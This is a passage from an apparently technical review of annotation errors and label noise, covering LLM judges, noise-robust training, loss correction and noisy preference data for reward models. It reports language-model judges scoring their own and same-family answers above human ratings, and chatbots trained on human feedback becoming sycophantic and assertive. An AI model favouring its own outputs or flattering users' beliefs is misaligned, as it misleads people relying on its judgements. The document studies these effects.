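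Language models are particularly useful for finding labels that people forgot. In the multilingual project described in *WhoSaidIt*, an expert settled the labels of a set of items chosen for disagreement. The labels annotators had applied were usually right, with a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But for many labels, annotators had missed about half of the items that should have had them. We would expect such omissions if leaving a box unticked is the default.

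Other projects use language models to save expert time. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a satellite-image labelling project that used the model's stated uncertainty to help decide which images needed an expert. This cut costs and largely preserved quality. *DALL* (2026) is more cautious, citing a study in which small models trained on a few expert labels soon outperformed GPT-3.5 as annotators. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so that result is weak evidence about current models.

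Two language models can make the same mistake, so a high rate of agreement between them can overstate how accurate the labels are. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a language model produced the reference labels for 1,065 test items, and a model from a different family gave the same answer on 96.5% of them. The 37 disagreements are useful candidates for review, but the remaining items may include mistakes that both models made.

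Language models also have habitual scores. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate one another's answers to 596 prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. Most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale adjusted to a maximum of 1. Many of the answers were good, so high scores alone do not prove a habit. But a model that gives nearly everything a top score is hard to distinguish from an annotator who always clicks the same point.

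Three trained people also rated each answer, so the researchers could separate habits from real differences in quality. Their statistical model can be simplified to:

model's score = leniency + slope × human score + own-answer bonus + same-family bonus

A slope near zero would mean that the score hardly depends on quality. The bonuses measure favouritism. In one simulated example, the slope is 0.8 and the own-answer bonus is 0.25, so an answer with a human score of 0.5 receives 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it did not. Among the real models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, and favoured answers from models in the same family. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

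A project can run the same comparison on a few hundred items with careful human ratings before it relies on a language model. The project can correct for leniency by subtracting a constant, but no correction will help if the slope is close to zero. It can also include the language model as another annotator in Dawid and Skene's model, with its own table of errors. Several models from one family should count as a group, since they are likely to share mistakes.

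### Errors that most annotators share

Methods that look for disagreement work best on scattered mistakes. The table compares how they handle three patterns of error.

| Method | Scattered mistakes | One annotator who always leaves the default | Most annotators leave the default on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Reduces them | Reduces the effect | Leaves the bias |
| Median or majority vote | Removes most | Removes the effect if others are careful | Makes the default the final label |
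| Dawid and Skene | Removes most | Removes the effect if there is enough overlap | Treats the default as correct |
| Confident learning | Flags most | Flags some, if others labelled similar items correctly | Flags few, and may flag correct labels |
| Language model as second opinion | Flags many, if it is good at the task | Flags many | Can flag them, unless it makes the same mistake |
| Expert review of a random sample | Measures them but corrects few | Measures the effect | Reveals the bias |

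When most annotators leave the default on long texts, Dawid and Skene's model can make the error worse. If only one person reads the long comments and labels some of them "bad", that person keeps disagreeing with the others, so the model estimates that they have a high false-alarm rate. Adding more annotators of the same kind cannot correct this error, which Chew and colleagues call item error.

Finding a shared error requires information from outside the group, such as a click log or an expert who judges items without seeing the existing labels. The expert's sample should cover the features that might affect attention. For example, an expert could check 200 short and 200 long comments, all recorded as "acceptable", and find that 4 of the short ones (2%) and 24 of the long ones (12%) are bad. Even with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points on the second figure, the difference is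 too large to be chance. If the dataset has 10,000 long comments recorded as "acceptable", roughly 1,200 of them are mislabelled, and the project should spend its relabelling budget there.

Experts need written criteria, or they may repeat the original mistakes. RVL-CDIP had none, so Larson and Leach wrote their own and revised them as the volunteers met unclear cases. An earlier check of 16,000 pages had estimated the error rate at 8.1%, close to the 9.0% that the full review found for the same kinds of error in the training data. But the sample did not reveal that press releases appeared in both "news article" and "presentation", and more often in the latter. The reviewers noticed this only after reading large parts of both categories.

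## Training a classifier on labels that still contain errors

Even after an audit and corrections, some wrong labels remain in the training set. They can make a classifier rely on spurious correlations in two ways. If annotators habitually click "acceptable" on long comments, the classifier can learn to treat length as a sign of acceptability. Scattered errors can also make the classifier rely more on a misleading correlation that is already in the data. For example, if most toxic comments in a dataset happen to come from football fans, team names predict toxicity even when every label is correct.

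### Models that learn annotators' habits

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. A few people wrote much of the material, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When the researchers added the writer's identity to each example, the accuracy of the language model BERT rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and by less than 2 points on the other two datasets. BERT could also identify some prolific writers from the text alone, with an F1 score of 0.8 for the most active writer in OpenBookQA.

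Geva and colleagues then trained BERT on examples from everyone except five less active writers and tested it on examples from those five. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups they tried was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other datasets, it fell in only about half the cases. Harder questions could also cause such a drop, so they moved some of a prolific writer's examples into the training set without changing its size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, which would not happen if difficulty alone had caused the drop. They recommend that different people produce the training and test data.

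These people wrote the text, so their style was part of the input. Annotators who only assign labels don't affect the text, so a model can connect their habits to it only if certain people labelled certain kinds of text, as in the example of the news site and the gaming forum. Their identity still helps to predict the labels. The blog post *Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022) describes a similar test on GoEmotions, a collection of comments that annotators labelled but did not write. A model predicted the label "excitement" more accurately when its input included the annotator's identity.

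Some newer models use this information deliberately. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give each annotator a vector, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. A second vector summarises the labels the person gave to other items. The model adds both vectors to its representation of the text, with weights that depend on the text. This improved predictions on six of eight datasets. On GoEmotions, one model's accuracy rose from 63% to as much as 70%, while adding the annotator's ID to the text instead lowered it to 61%.

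These scores measure how well the model predicts what a particular annotator recorded, and the same annotators appear in the training and test data. Someone who leaves every slider at 3 is perfectly predictable, which raises the score. The method could still reduce spurious correlations, because a model that is given each annotator's identity is less likely to attribute one person's defaults to gaming vocabulary. To score a new comment, the project could average the model's predictions for trusted annotators. But the annotator's identity doesn't help if everyone labels long texts more carelessly.

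### How random errors strengthen a misleading link

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) explain mathematically why random labelling errors can make a classifier rely on the wrong feature. They analyse a linear classifier with far more inputs than training items. Some inputs determine the true label. Others form a misleading feature that matches the label for most training items but not in general. The remaining thousands of inputs are irrelevant to the label, but they let the classifier memorise individual items.

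Many settings of the classifier's weights fit every recorded label. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Memorising an item adds to this sum, so training favours a feature that needs small weights and leaves few items to memorise.

Suppose there are 1,000 items and the misleading feature matches the true label for 900 of them. Without noise, the right feature predicts every label, while the misleading feature leaves 100 items for the classifier to memorise. If 25% of the labels are then flipped at random, the right feature fails on the 250 flipped items. The misleading feature fails on 225 of the 900 items it used to match and on 75 of the other 100, because the remaining 25 match once their labels are flipped. That leaves 300 items to memorise.

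If n is the number of items, g the share for which the misleading feature matches the true label, and h the share of flipped labels, the general formulas are:

right feature: n·h

misleading feature: n·(1 − g + (2g − 1)·h)

advantage of the right feature: n·(1 − g)·(1 − 2h)

| Labels flipped | Left by the right feature | Left by the misleading feature | Advantage of the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
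| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

The right feature is often more complicated than the misleading one and needs larger weights. Suppose the extra weight equals the weight needed to memorise 70 items. In a dataset of 1,000 items without label noise, using the right feature leaves 100 fewer items to memorise, so it requires less total weight than using the misleading feature. With 25% noise it leaves only 50 fewer, so the misleading feature requires less. Doubling the dataset to 2,000 items at the same noise rate raises the difference to 100, and the right feature again requires less.

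Real classifiers mix both features, so the change is gradual. In a simulation with 1,000 items and a misleading feature that matched 99% of the labels, Qiao and Low found that noise raised the error rate much more on the exceptions than on the other items. More data reduced both error rates.

These results assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Careless errors can follow the misleading feature, and then far fewer of them do the same damage. Suppose that annotators judge by the misleading feature on 50 of the 100 exceptions and label everything else correctly. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but the classifier would have to memorise 50 items whichever feature it used, so the right feature has lost its advantage. Random errors would have to affect 50% of the labels to have the same effect. More data would not help, because doubling the dataset would leave 100 items to memorise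 for each feature.

### Training methods that resist noise

Some training methods should limit this damage. Qiao and Low tested several that require data from more than one source. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) trains a model to use features for which the same classifier works best in every source. V-REx penalises differences in error between sources. Strong penalties in either method also hinder the model from memorising mislabelled items.

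The first experiments used pictures of digits whose colour was a misleading feature. The colour matched the label for 90% of the training pictures in one source and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set. The next experiments used three real datasets. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds, and shows most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. CelebA is used to classify hair colour and contains few blond men. CivilComments is used to classify comments as toxic or not, and mentions of an identity group can mislead the classifier. For these three datasets, the table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

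| Dataset | Ordinary training, no added noise | Ordinary training, 10% noise | IRM, 10% noise | V-REx, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 97.1% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 84.1% |
| Waterbirds, two sources | 81.5% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA, two sources | 71.7% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments, two sources | 69.2% | 59.8% | 54.8% | 58.7% |

IRM and V-REx both clearly helped with the coloured digits. The difference was even larger with 25% noise, where IRM reached 73.2% and ordinary training 39.5%. IRM did worse than ordinary training on all three real datasets, while V-REx did better than ordinary training on two of them. When the researchers treated each group in Waterbirds and CelebA as its own source, ordinary training did better than both methods under 10% noise.

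Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. The models for the real datasets were pretrained on other data, so they needed little further training and had less opportunity to memorise errors. A misleading feature is also not always easier to learn than the right one. For example, a person's gender may be harder to recognise in a picture than blond hair. Finally, the sources for Waterbirds and CelebA differed by less than 2 percentage points in how often the misleading feature matched the label, compared with 10 points for the digits.

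Other methods train a preliminary model and give extra weight to the items it gets wrong, assuming these are informative exceptions such as waterbirds on land. But a correct prediction also counts as wrong when the item is mislabelled, so these methods can emphasise labelling errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each training item with a small reference set of correctly labelled exceptions. A landbird labelled "waterbird" looks unlike the waterbirds in this set, so it gets little weight.

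With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped at random, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.3%. Group DRO, a widely used method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached 52.2%, and a method that corrects labels by comparing each item with its neighbours reached 68.9%. The researchers also put all the errors in the groups of exceptions, which is closer to what happens when annotators approve long toxic comments without checking them carefully. With 60% of those labels wrong, the new method reached 78.3%, while the neighbour method fell to 7.5%. The new method needs a reference set with correct labels and examples from every group to be this robust, so some careful labelling is still necessary.

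If a misleading property such as text length is known for every training item, the training loss can account for it. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) prove in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* that suitable multipliers in the loss for typical items and exceptions keep the worst-group error low, even if some labels are corrupted. Their proof covers a simple linear model, so it does not guarantee the same result for language models.

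### Whether noise averages out with enough data

Some well-known experiments suggest that label errors do little harm when the dataset is large. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled pictures for each one. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, but a neural network trained on them still reached 91% accuracy. The random labels were spread about equally across the digits, so their effects largely cancelled out.

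As noise increased, the network needed more correct labels as well as more labels overall. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Errors that favoured particular digits did little extra damage as long as the correct label remained the most common one. In these experiments, the chance of an error could depend on the digit but not on the individual picture.

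*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a formula for how much random errors reduce the usefulness of training data when there are two possible labels. If a share h of D labels is flipped, they are about as useful as D(1 − 2h)² correct ones. By this formula, 10,000 labels are as useful as 6,400 correct ones when 10% are flipped, 2,500 when 25% are flipped and 400 when 40% are flipped. The derivation assumes that the flip rate is known and that training corrects for it.

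*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports that random label errors had a modest effect on a text classifier trained on 2,818 items. Accuracy did not detectably change with 10% of the labels wrong, but it fell by 3.4 points with 20% wrong and by 8.7 points with 40%. When every wrong label was instead the option that models most often confused with the correct one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points with 20% wrong. Default responses also concentrate errors on one option, though not necessarily a plausible one, and the experiment did not separate the effect of concentration from that of plausibility. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may have exaggerated the 7.4-point drop.

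In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) make the best recent case for ignoring label noise, even when errors depend on the item. They prove that ordinary training is close to the best possible strategy for a learner that sees only noisy labels. With enough data, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy if every item has one certain true label and that label is the one most likely to be recorded. With ten classes, this is possible even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong. If some items are ambiguous, only uniform noise is sure to be harmless.

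Their measure of how much information survives the noise is called relative signal strength. For two labels it is:

relative signal strength = (recorded share − 0.5) / (careful share − 0.5)

The two shares are the proportion of recorded labels and the proportion of careful labels that would be "toxic" for the text. The measure is zero if one share is above 0.5 and the other is below it. In this invented example, annotators miss 5% of toxic short texts and 30% of toxic long ones, and never label an acceptable text toxic.

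| Text | Careful share | Recorded share | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly toxic, short | 100% | 95% | 0.9 |
| Clearly toxic, long | 100% | 70% | 0.4 |
| Borderline, short | 60% | 57% | 0.7 |
| Borderline, long | 60% | 42% | 0 |

With enough data, a classifier that picks the more likely label will classify clearly toxic texts correctly whatever their length. It will need more examples of the long ones, roughly five times as many if the error shrinks at the rate in Zhu and colleagues' bounds. But it will label long borderline texts acceptable, and more data will only make that outcome more certain. If annotators missed 60% of toxic long texts, the classifier would misclassify even the clearly toxic long ones. No method that learns only from these labels can avoid such errors without further assumptions.

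Label errors distort predicted ratings more easily than predicted categories. A model that predicts an average rating will reproduce any shift that errors cause in that average, as in the first example of text length and toxicity. A classifier's probabilities shift in the same way, so ranking comments for review by these probabilities will place long toxic comments too low.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their advice on human labels for small photographs. They took picture features from DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled pictures, and trained only a simple linear classifier on the noisy labels. With about 40% of the labels wrong, it reached 95.7% accuracy on ten classes. On a set with 100 classes, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier method. Part of this lead must come from the quality of DINOv2's features. When the researchers trained a full network on noisy labels,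 it memorised many of the errors and did worse. In the ten-class data, they estimated that human errors had changed the most likely label for no more than 4% of the pictures. A project with careless annotators can't assume its figure is this low.

### Loss correction with a table of error rates

If a project knows how often annotators mistake each class for another, it can allow for these mistakes during training. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to do this. Both use a table like those in Dawid and Skene's model, but with one table for the whole dataset. Suppose annotators miss 20% of toxic texts and label all acceptable texts correctly:

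| True label | Recorded "acceptable" | Recorded "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 100% | 0% |
| Toxic | 20% | 80% |

Forward correction adjusts the model's predictions for labelling errors before comparing them with the recorded labels. For example, if annotators label 80% of toxic texts "toxic" and never give that label to other texts, the program multiplies the model's estimate that a text is toxic by 0.8. An estimate of 90% becomes a 72% chance that the recorded label is "toxic". If similar texts have that label 72% of the time, the model can keep its estimate of 90%. Without the correction, training would push the estimate down to 72%.

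Backward correction changes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, by multiplying it by the inverse of the table. For this table, the corrected losses are:

recorded "acceptable": loss for "acceptable"

recorded "toxic": 1.25 × loss for "toxic" − 0.25 × loss for "acceptable"

A toxic text gets the label "toxic" 80% of the time and "acceptable" 20% of the time. Its average corrected loss therefore equals the loss for "toxic" (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), because the terms for "acceptable" cancel (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0). On average, training proceeds as if the labels were correct. Both corrections are mathematically sound if the table is right, but forward correction worked better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

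The table of how often annotators give each label to each class is usually unknown. Experts can check some of the labels to estimate it. Patrini and colleagues instead estimate it from the noisy labels alone. They train an ordinary model on those labels, then find the item with the highest predicted probability for each class. If that item certainly belongs to the class, the model's predicted probabilities for it estimate how often annotators give that class each label. In their experiments, errors in this estimate were the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

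A single table cannot describe carelessness that depends on length. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of short and long texts, and 10% of each group is toxic. As before, annotators miss 5% of the toxic short texts and 30% of the toxic long ones, so the recorded rates are 9.5% and 7%. The average miss rate is 17.5%, so correcting with one table divides both recorded rates by 0.825.

| | Short texts | Long texts | Difference |
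|---|---|---|---|
| True toxic rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Recorded rate | 9.5% | 7% | 2.5 points |
| After one average correction | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 points |
| After separate corrections | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The average correction gets the overall rate right, but it keeps the false link with length and slightly increases the difference between short and long texts. Estimating the table from the most confident predictions could leave a similar difference. The most confident "toxic" predictions would be for toxic short texts, which are labelled "toxic" 95% of the time, so the program would use a 5% miss rate for all texts. The corrected rates would then be 10% for short texts and 7.4% for long ones.

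Separate tables for short and long texts remove the link, but they need many expert labels. An expert would have to read about 1,000 random long texts to find 100 toxic ones from which to estimate the 30% miss rate. The estimate would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the corrected rate for long texts could fall anywhere between about 8.9% and 11.5%. Separate tables are still better than a single table if the project has correctly guessed that length is the problem, but they would not correct a link with some other property.

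### Testing the trained classifier

A project needs a carefully labelled test set to find out whether the classifier has copied the annotators' errors. Suppose the test set has 100 toxic short texts and 100 toxic long ones. The original annotators caught 95 of the short texts and 70 of the long ones. The classifier catches 90 of the short texts and 65 of the long ones, all of which the annotators had also caught.

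| | Toxic short texts caught | Toxic long texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against the annotators' labels | 90 of 95 (95%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Measured against careful labels | 90 of 100 (90%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

Measured with the careful labels, the difference is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 11. It could still be missed in overall accuracy, because most texts are acceptable. In the benchmarks Jo and colleagues used, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 92.1% on CivilComments but only 58.6% on the worst group. The test set should therefore contain enough toxic long texts to measure them separately, and its labels should come from people who did not label the training data.

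A difference in the classifier's results between short and long texts doesn't prove that it uses length, since long texts may also be more subtle. Comparing pairs of texts that differ only in the suspect property tests this more directly. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used such pairs of pictures in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* to study how few examples a network needs to learn a false link. They added a small pattern to a few training pictures of one class. They then added the pattern to test pictures and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a threshold (10 percentage points for ten classes).

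With some patterns, one to three examples among at least 50,000 training pictures were enough for the network to link the pattern to a label. Accuracy on normal test pictures hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the link. A network can learn a link that is rare in a large dataset, although these patterns were artificial and always the same, which made them easier to learn than most properties of text.

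To test whether length affects the classifier's answers, a project could add a few neutral sentences to each of 400 toxic comments. Suppose the classifier changes its answer from "toxic" to "acceptable" for 60 of them and from "acceptable" to "toxic" for 12. If the additions had no effect, changes in the two directions would be about equally common, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely. Careful annotators should check that the longer versions are still toxic. As a comparison, the project should also reword the comments without making them longer, because any edit can change some answers.

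*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses this sensitivity to editing to find exceptions when nobody knows which property to suspect. After training, the method alters every training input in the same way and records which predictions change. The model uses a shared rule to classify items that fit a misleading link, so those predictions are stable. It fits the exceptions one by one, and their predictions change much more often. Giving these items more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The model probably also fits mislabelled items one by one, so people should read the items the method finds before giving them more weight.

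Results by annotator and batch can show where a false link came from. If annotators received texts at random, a model should not be able to predict who labelled a text from the text itself. If the model can, certain people probably labelled certain kinds of text. The project can also retrain the classifier without one annotator or batch and test it on the careful labels. Suppose the share of toxic long texts it catches rises from 65% to 80% without a batch from the end of a long shift, but stays near 65% when the project removes random sets of the same size. That batch is then a likely source of the link, and the project should relabel its long texts first. The same comparison works for labels from different versions of a rating screen, as in Kern and colleagues' experiment with tweets.

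Each version needs several training runs, because chance alone can change the results. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, two runs on the same 564 items differed by more than 2 points in accuracy, although runs on the full dataset were almost identical. Results on a small group, such as toxic long texts, are likely to vary more.

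## Careless choices in preference data and reward models

When an annotator compares two responses and clicks without reading, the dataset still records one of them as better. This leaves no visible trace, unlike a careless rating, which can show up as a slider that stayed at 3. The harm to a reward model depends on how the annotator picked the response.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually train reward models on preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

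chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If p is the chance that annotators prefer A, the gap is:

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. Over many similar pairs, this loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a choice equals the share of pairs in which it was recorded. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation. When 20% of the labels were flipped for a pair whose winner was certain, the predicted preference for that winner settled near 80%.

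### Annotators who choose at random

Suppose careful annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, but 20% of annotators are careless and choose at random. The recorded share of choices for A is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, so the score gap between A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. The table gives the same calculation for weaker and stronger preferences.

| Careful annotators prefer A | Recorded share | True score gap | Learned score gap |
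|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Random choices don't change which response wins on average, but they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If 20% of annotators choose at random, half of their choices are wrong on average, which has the same effect as flipping 10% of the labels. The recorded share preferring either response then can't exceed 90%, so the learned reward gap can't exceed 2.20.

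The compression also makes the scores inconsistent with one another. If careful annotators prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead of C by 4.39. With the careless annotators included, the gaps are 1.52 between A and B, 1.52 between B and C, and 2.09 between A and C. The first two add up to 3.04 rather than 2.09, so no set of three scores fits all three gaps, and the reward model can only approximate them.

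With enough data, a model can still learn the right order. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove this for a simplified language model and randomly flipped labels. If the two kinds of example are well separated, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate approaches 50%, and the tolerable rate rises with dataset size. The model needs far more data if they are poorly separated.

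### Annotators who take a shortcut

Suppose two responses are equally good, so careful annotators choose each one half the time. The careless 20% pick the longer response 70% of the time. The longer response then wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to give it an extra reward of ln(0.54 / 0.46), or about 0.16. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of this extra reward more precise.

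The bias can also reverse weak preferences. If careful annotators prefer the shorter response by 53% to 47%, the longer one wins 51.6% of the recorded comparisons. The reversal happens whenever careful annotators favour the shorter response by less than 55% to 45%.

An annotator can produce the same figures without preferring longer responses. Suppose a project compares a new chatbot with an old one and always shows the new one on the left. If the new chatbot writes the longer response in 70% of pairs, an annotator who always clicks left will pick the longer response 70% of the time. If 20% of annotators always click left, the new chatbot will also win 60% of the comparisons between equally good responses, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41.

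Randomly choosing which response goes on which side, separately for each pair and annotator, breaks this link. Someone who always clicks left then picks each response half the time, so the 90% preference in the first example becomes 82% again. Randomisation turns a false preference into random noise, but it cannot recover the lost information. The project should also record which response was on which side. If a fifth of annotators always click left, the left side will win about 60% of all comparisons. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the habit would be easy to see.

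### How training enlarges a small bias

A reward of 0.16 for length looks harmless, since it changes a 50% preference to only 54%. But developers use the reward model to train a chatbot, and this can make the bias much larger. The chatbot learns to earn high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is:

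new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model, is meant to produce the same result. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give a short or a long response, and both are equally good, the reward of 0.16 multiplies the odds of a long response by e^(0.16/β).

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Long responses after training |
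|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

With β at 1, 54% of the chatbot's responses are long, the same rate at which annotators chose long responses. At 0.1, a common setting for DPO, five in six are long. The table also holds when individual responses differ in quality, provided that short and long ones have the same range of quality. Training enlarges these real differences in quality too, but they do not offset the bias towards length.

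Developers can also use a reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several generated responses. If 20 candidates are equally good and half of all responses are long, even a reward of 0.01 for length would lead the program to choose a long one almost every time, because the chance that all 20 are short is less than one in a million.

Real training often stops before it reaches the ideal result. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, for example, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their chatbots for only 20 steps to avoid optimising too far. The formula therefore shows the direction of the change and how far it could go, but a particular chatbot may change less.

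Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what the user already believes, is a well-studied case of this amplification. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues. It shows that the direction of the change depends on a covariance, calculated over the responses of the chatbot before training, between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward. If each response either endorses the belief or does not, the covariance is:

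covariance = s × (1 − s) × gap in average reward

Here s is the share of responses that endorse the belief. Suppose s is 30% and these responses receive 0.2 more reward on average than the others. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, so with β = 1 the share should rise from 30% to about 34%. A smaller β would produce a larger rise.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Annotators may be taking a shortcut, because agreement is easier to recognise than accuracy. But attentive annotators who share the user's belief could show the same preference, so sycophancy does not prove that the labelling was careless.

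In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that assertive wording distorted annotators' judgements of how many factual errors a response contained. They also reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback made models more assertive. The models in that study are long out of date.

### How much noise public datasets contain

Pan and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in five datasets that developers use to train reward models. One of them, HH-RLHF, contains people's choices between chatbot responses, and another, SHP, contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

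| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

"Noisy" here means that Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, flagged the label as probably wrong. The researchers don't mention having people check whether the flagged labels were wrong. The lack of a described check matters most for the two highest figures. If a classifier's predictions had nothing to do with the labels, confident learning would flag about half of a balanced dataset, even if every label were correct. A rate of 48% could therefore mean that the labels are very poor or that the classifier could not predict them.

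The form of the data may also explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time, which suits HelpSteer because its annotators rated each response separately. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose between two responses. A good response can lose to a better one, and a program that scores the losing response on its own may treat the loss as a mistake.

The low figures are not reassuring either, since confident learning can miss errors that many annotators share.

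Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%, and Wang and colleagues cite a usual range of 20% to 40% for preference datasets. These figures don't separate careless choices from honest disagreement, so a project should not use them to estimate how many annotators were careless.

### Mouse movements and eye tracking

Recording what annotators do before they choose could help to separate the two. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded where people looked and moved the mouse while they judged chatbot responses. In total, 83 MTurk workers completed 1,336 tasks. In each task, the worker asked at least three questions about a topic, then either scored each response from 1 to 5 or chose between two responses shown side by side. A program estimated the worker's gaze from their webcam about ten times a second.

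Some people barely read the responses they judge. In a study that tracked workers' eyes by webcam, 39 of the 83 workers had too little gaze data on the responses or had viewed too little of the text. A poor webcam could also cause this, so the researchers read the workers' summaries of their conversations before deciding whom to exclude. They removed 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks.

Chang and colleagues noticed that workers rarely gave different scores within a session, though they do not say how rarely. To get more varied answers, they asked workers whether each response was better than the previous one. Workers preferred the current response in 70% of cases.

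Both patterns could come from default ratings, but they could also reflect the actual quality of the responses. The same chatbot answered every question about a topic, so its responses may have been equally good. Later responses may also have been more useful because they answered follow-up questions. To test for default ratings, a project could insert an obviously bad response into some sessions and see whether raters score it lower.

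The recordings helped predict which of two responses a worker would prefer. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, while one that also used gaze and mouse data was right 64% of the time. The 64% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the most useful features from the whole dataset, including the parts they later used for testing. When the model used all the features, its accuracy was 61%.

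Workers were more likely to prefer a response if they had read further into it. People may stop reading a response because they dislike it, so a short reading time is weak evidence of carelessness. Choosing between two long responses without scrolling through either is more suspicious. Mouse movements are most informative for long responses, because people have to scroll to read them. For short responses, the mouse often stayed elsewhere on the screen.

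A project can log scrolling without filming anyone. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's eyes or mouse movements without consent. They also found that workers read the left response faster than the right one, which is another reason to randomise which response appears on each side.

### Whether an annotator's state affects the choices

Annotators who read every response may still choose differently when they are tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that such changes in choice could bias reward models. They define a rater's state as their current emotions, attention and self-control. A "rater state shift" is a lasting change in that state caused by the work or by outside pressures. It becomes a "confound" when the preference label reflects the annotator's state instead of a stable judgement about the responses.

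In their model, each state has its own Bradley-Terry scores, and the reward model learns from the average of the resulting preferences. Suppose two responses are equally good, but annotators at the end of a long shift choose the more soothing one 60% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from such shifts, the soothing response wins 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53% of the comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias, even if the annotators' lapses were independent.

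Annotators who work under the same stressful conditions may also make correlated errors. If the correlation between any two annotators' errors is 0.1, the average of 100 annotators' ratings is only as precise as the average from about nine independent annotators.

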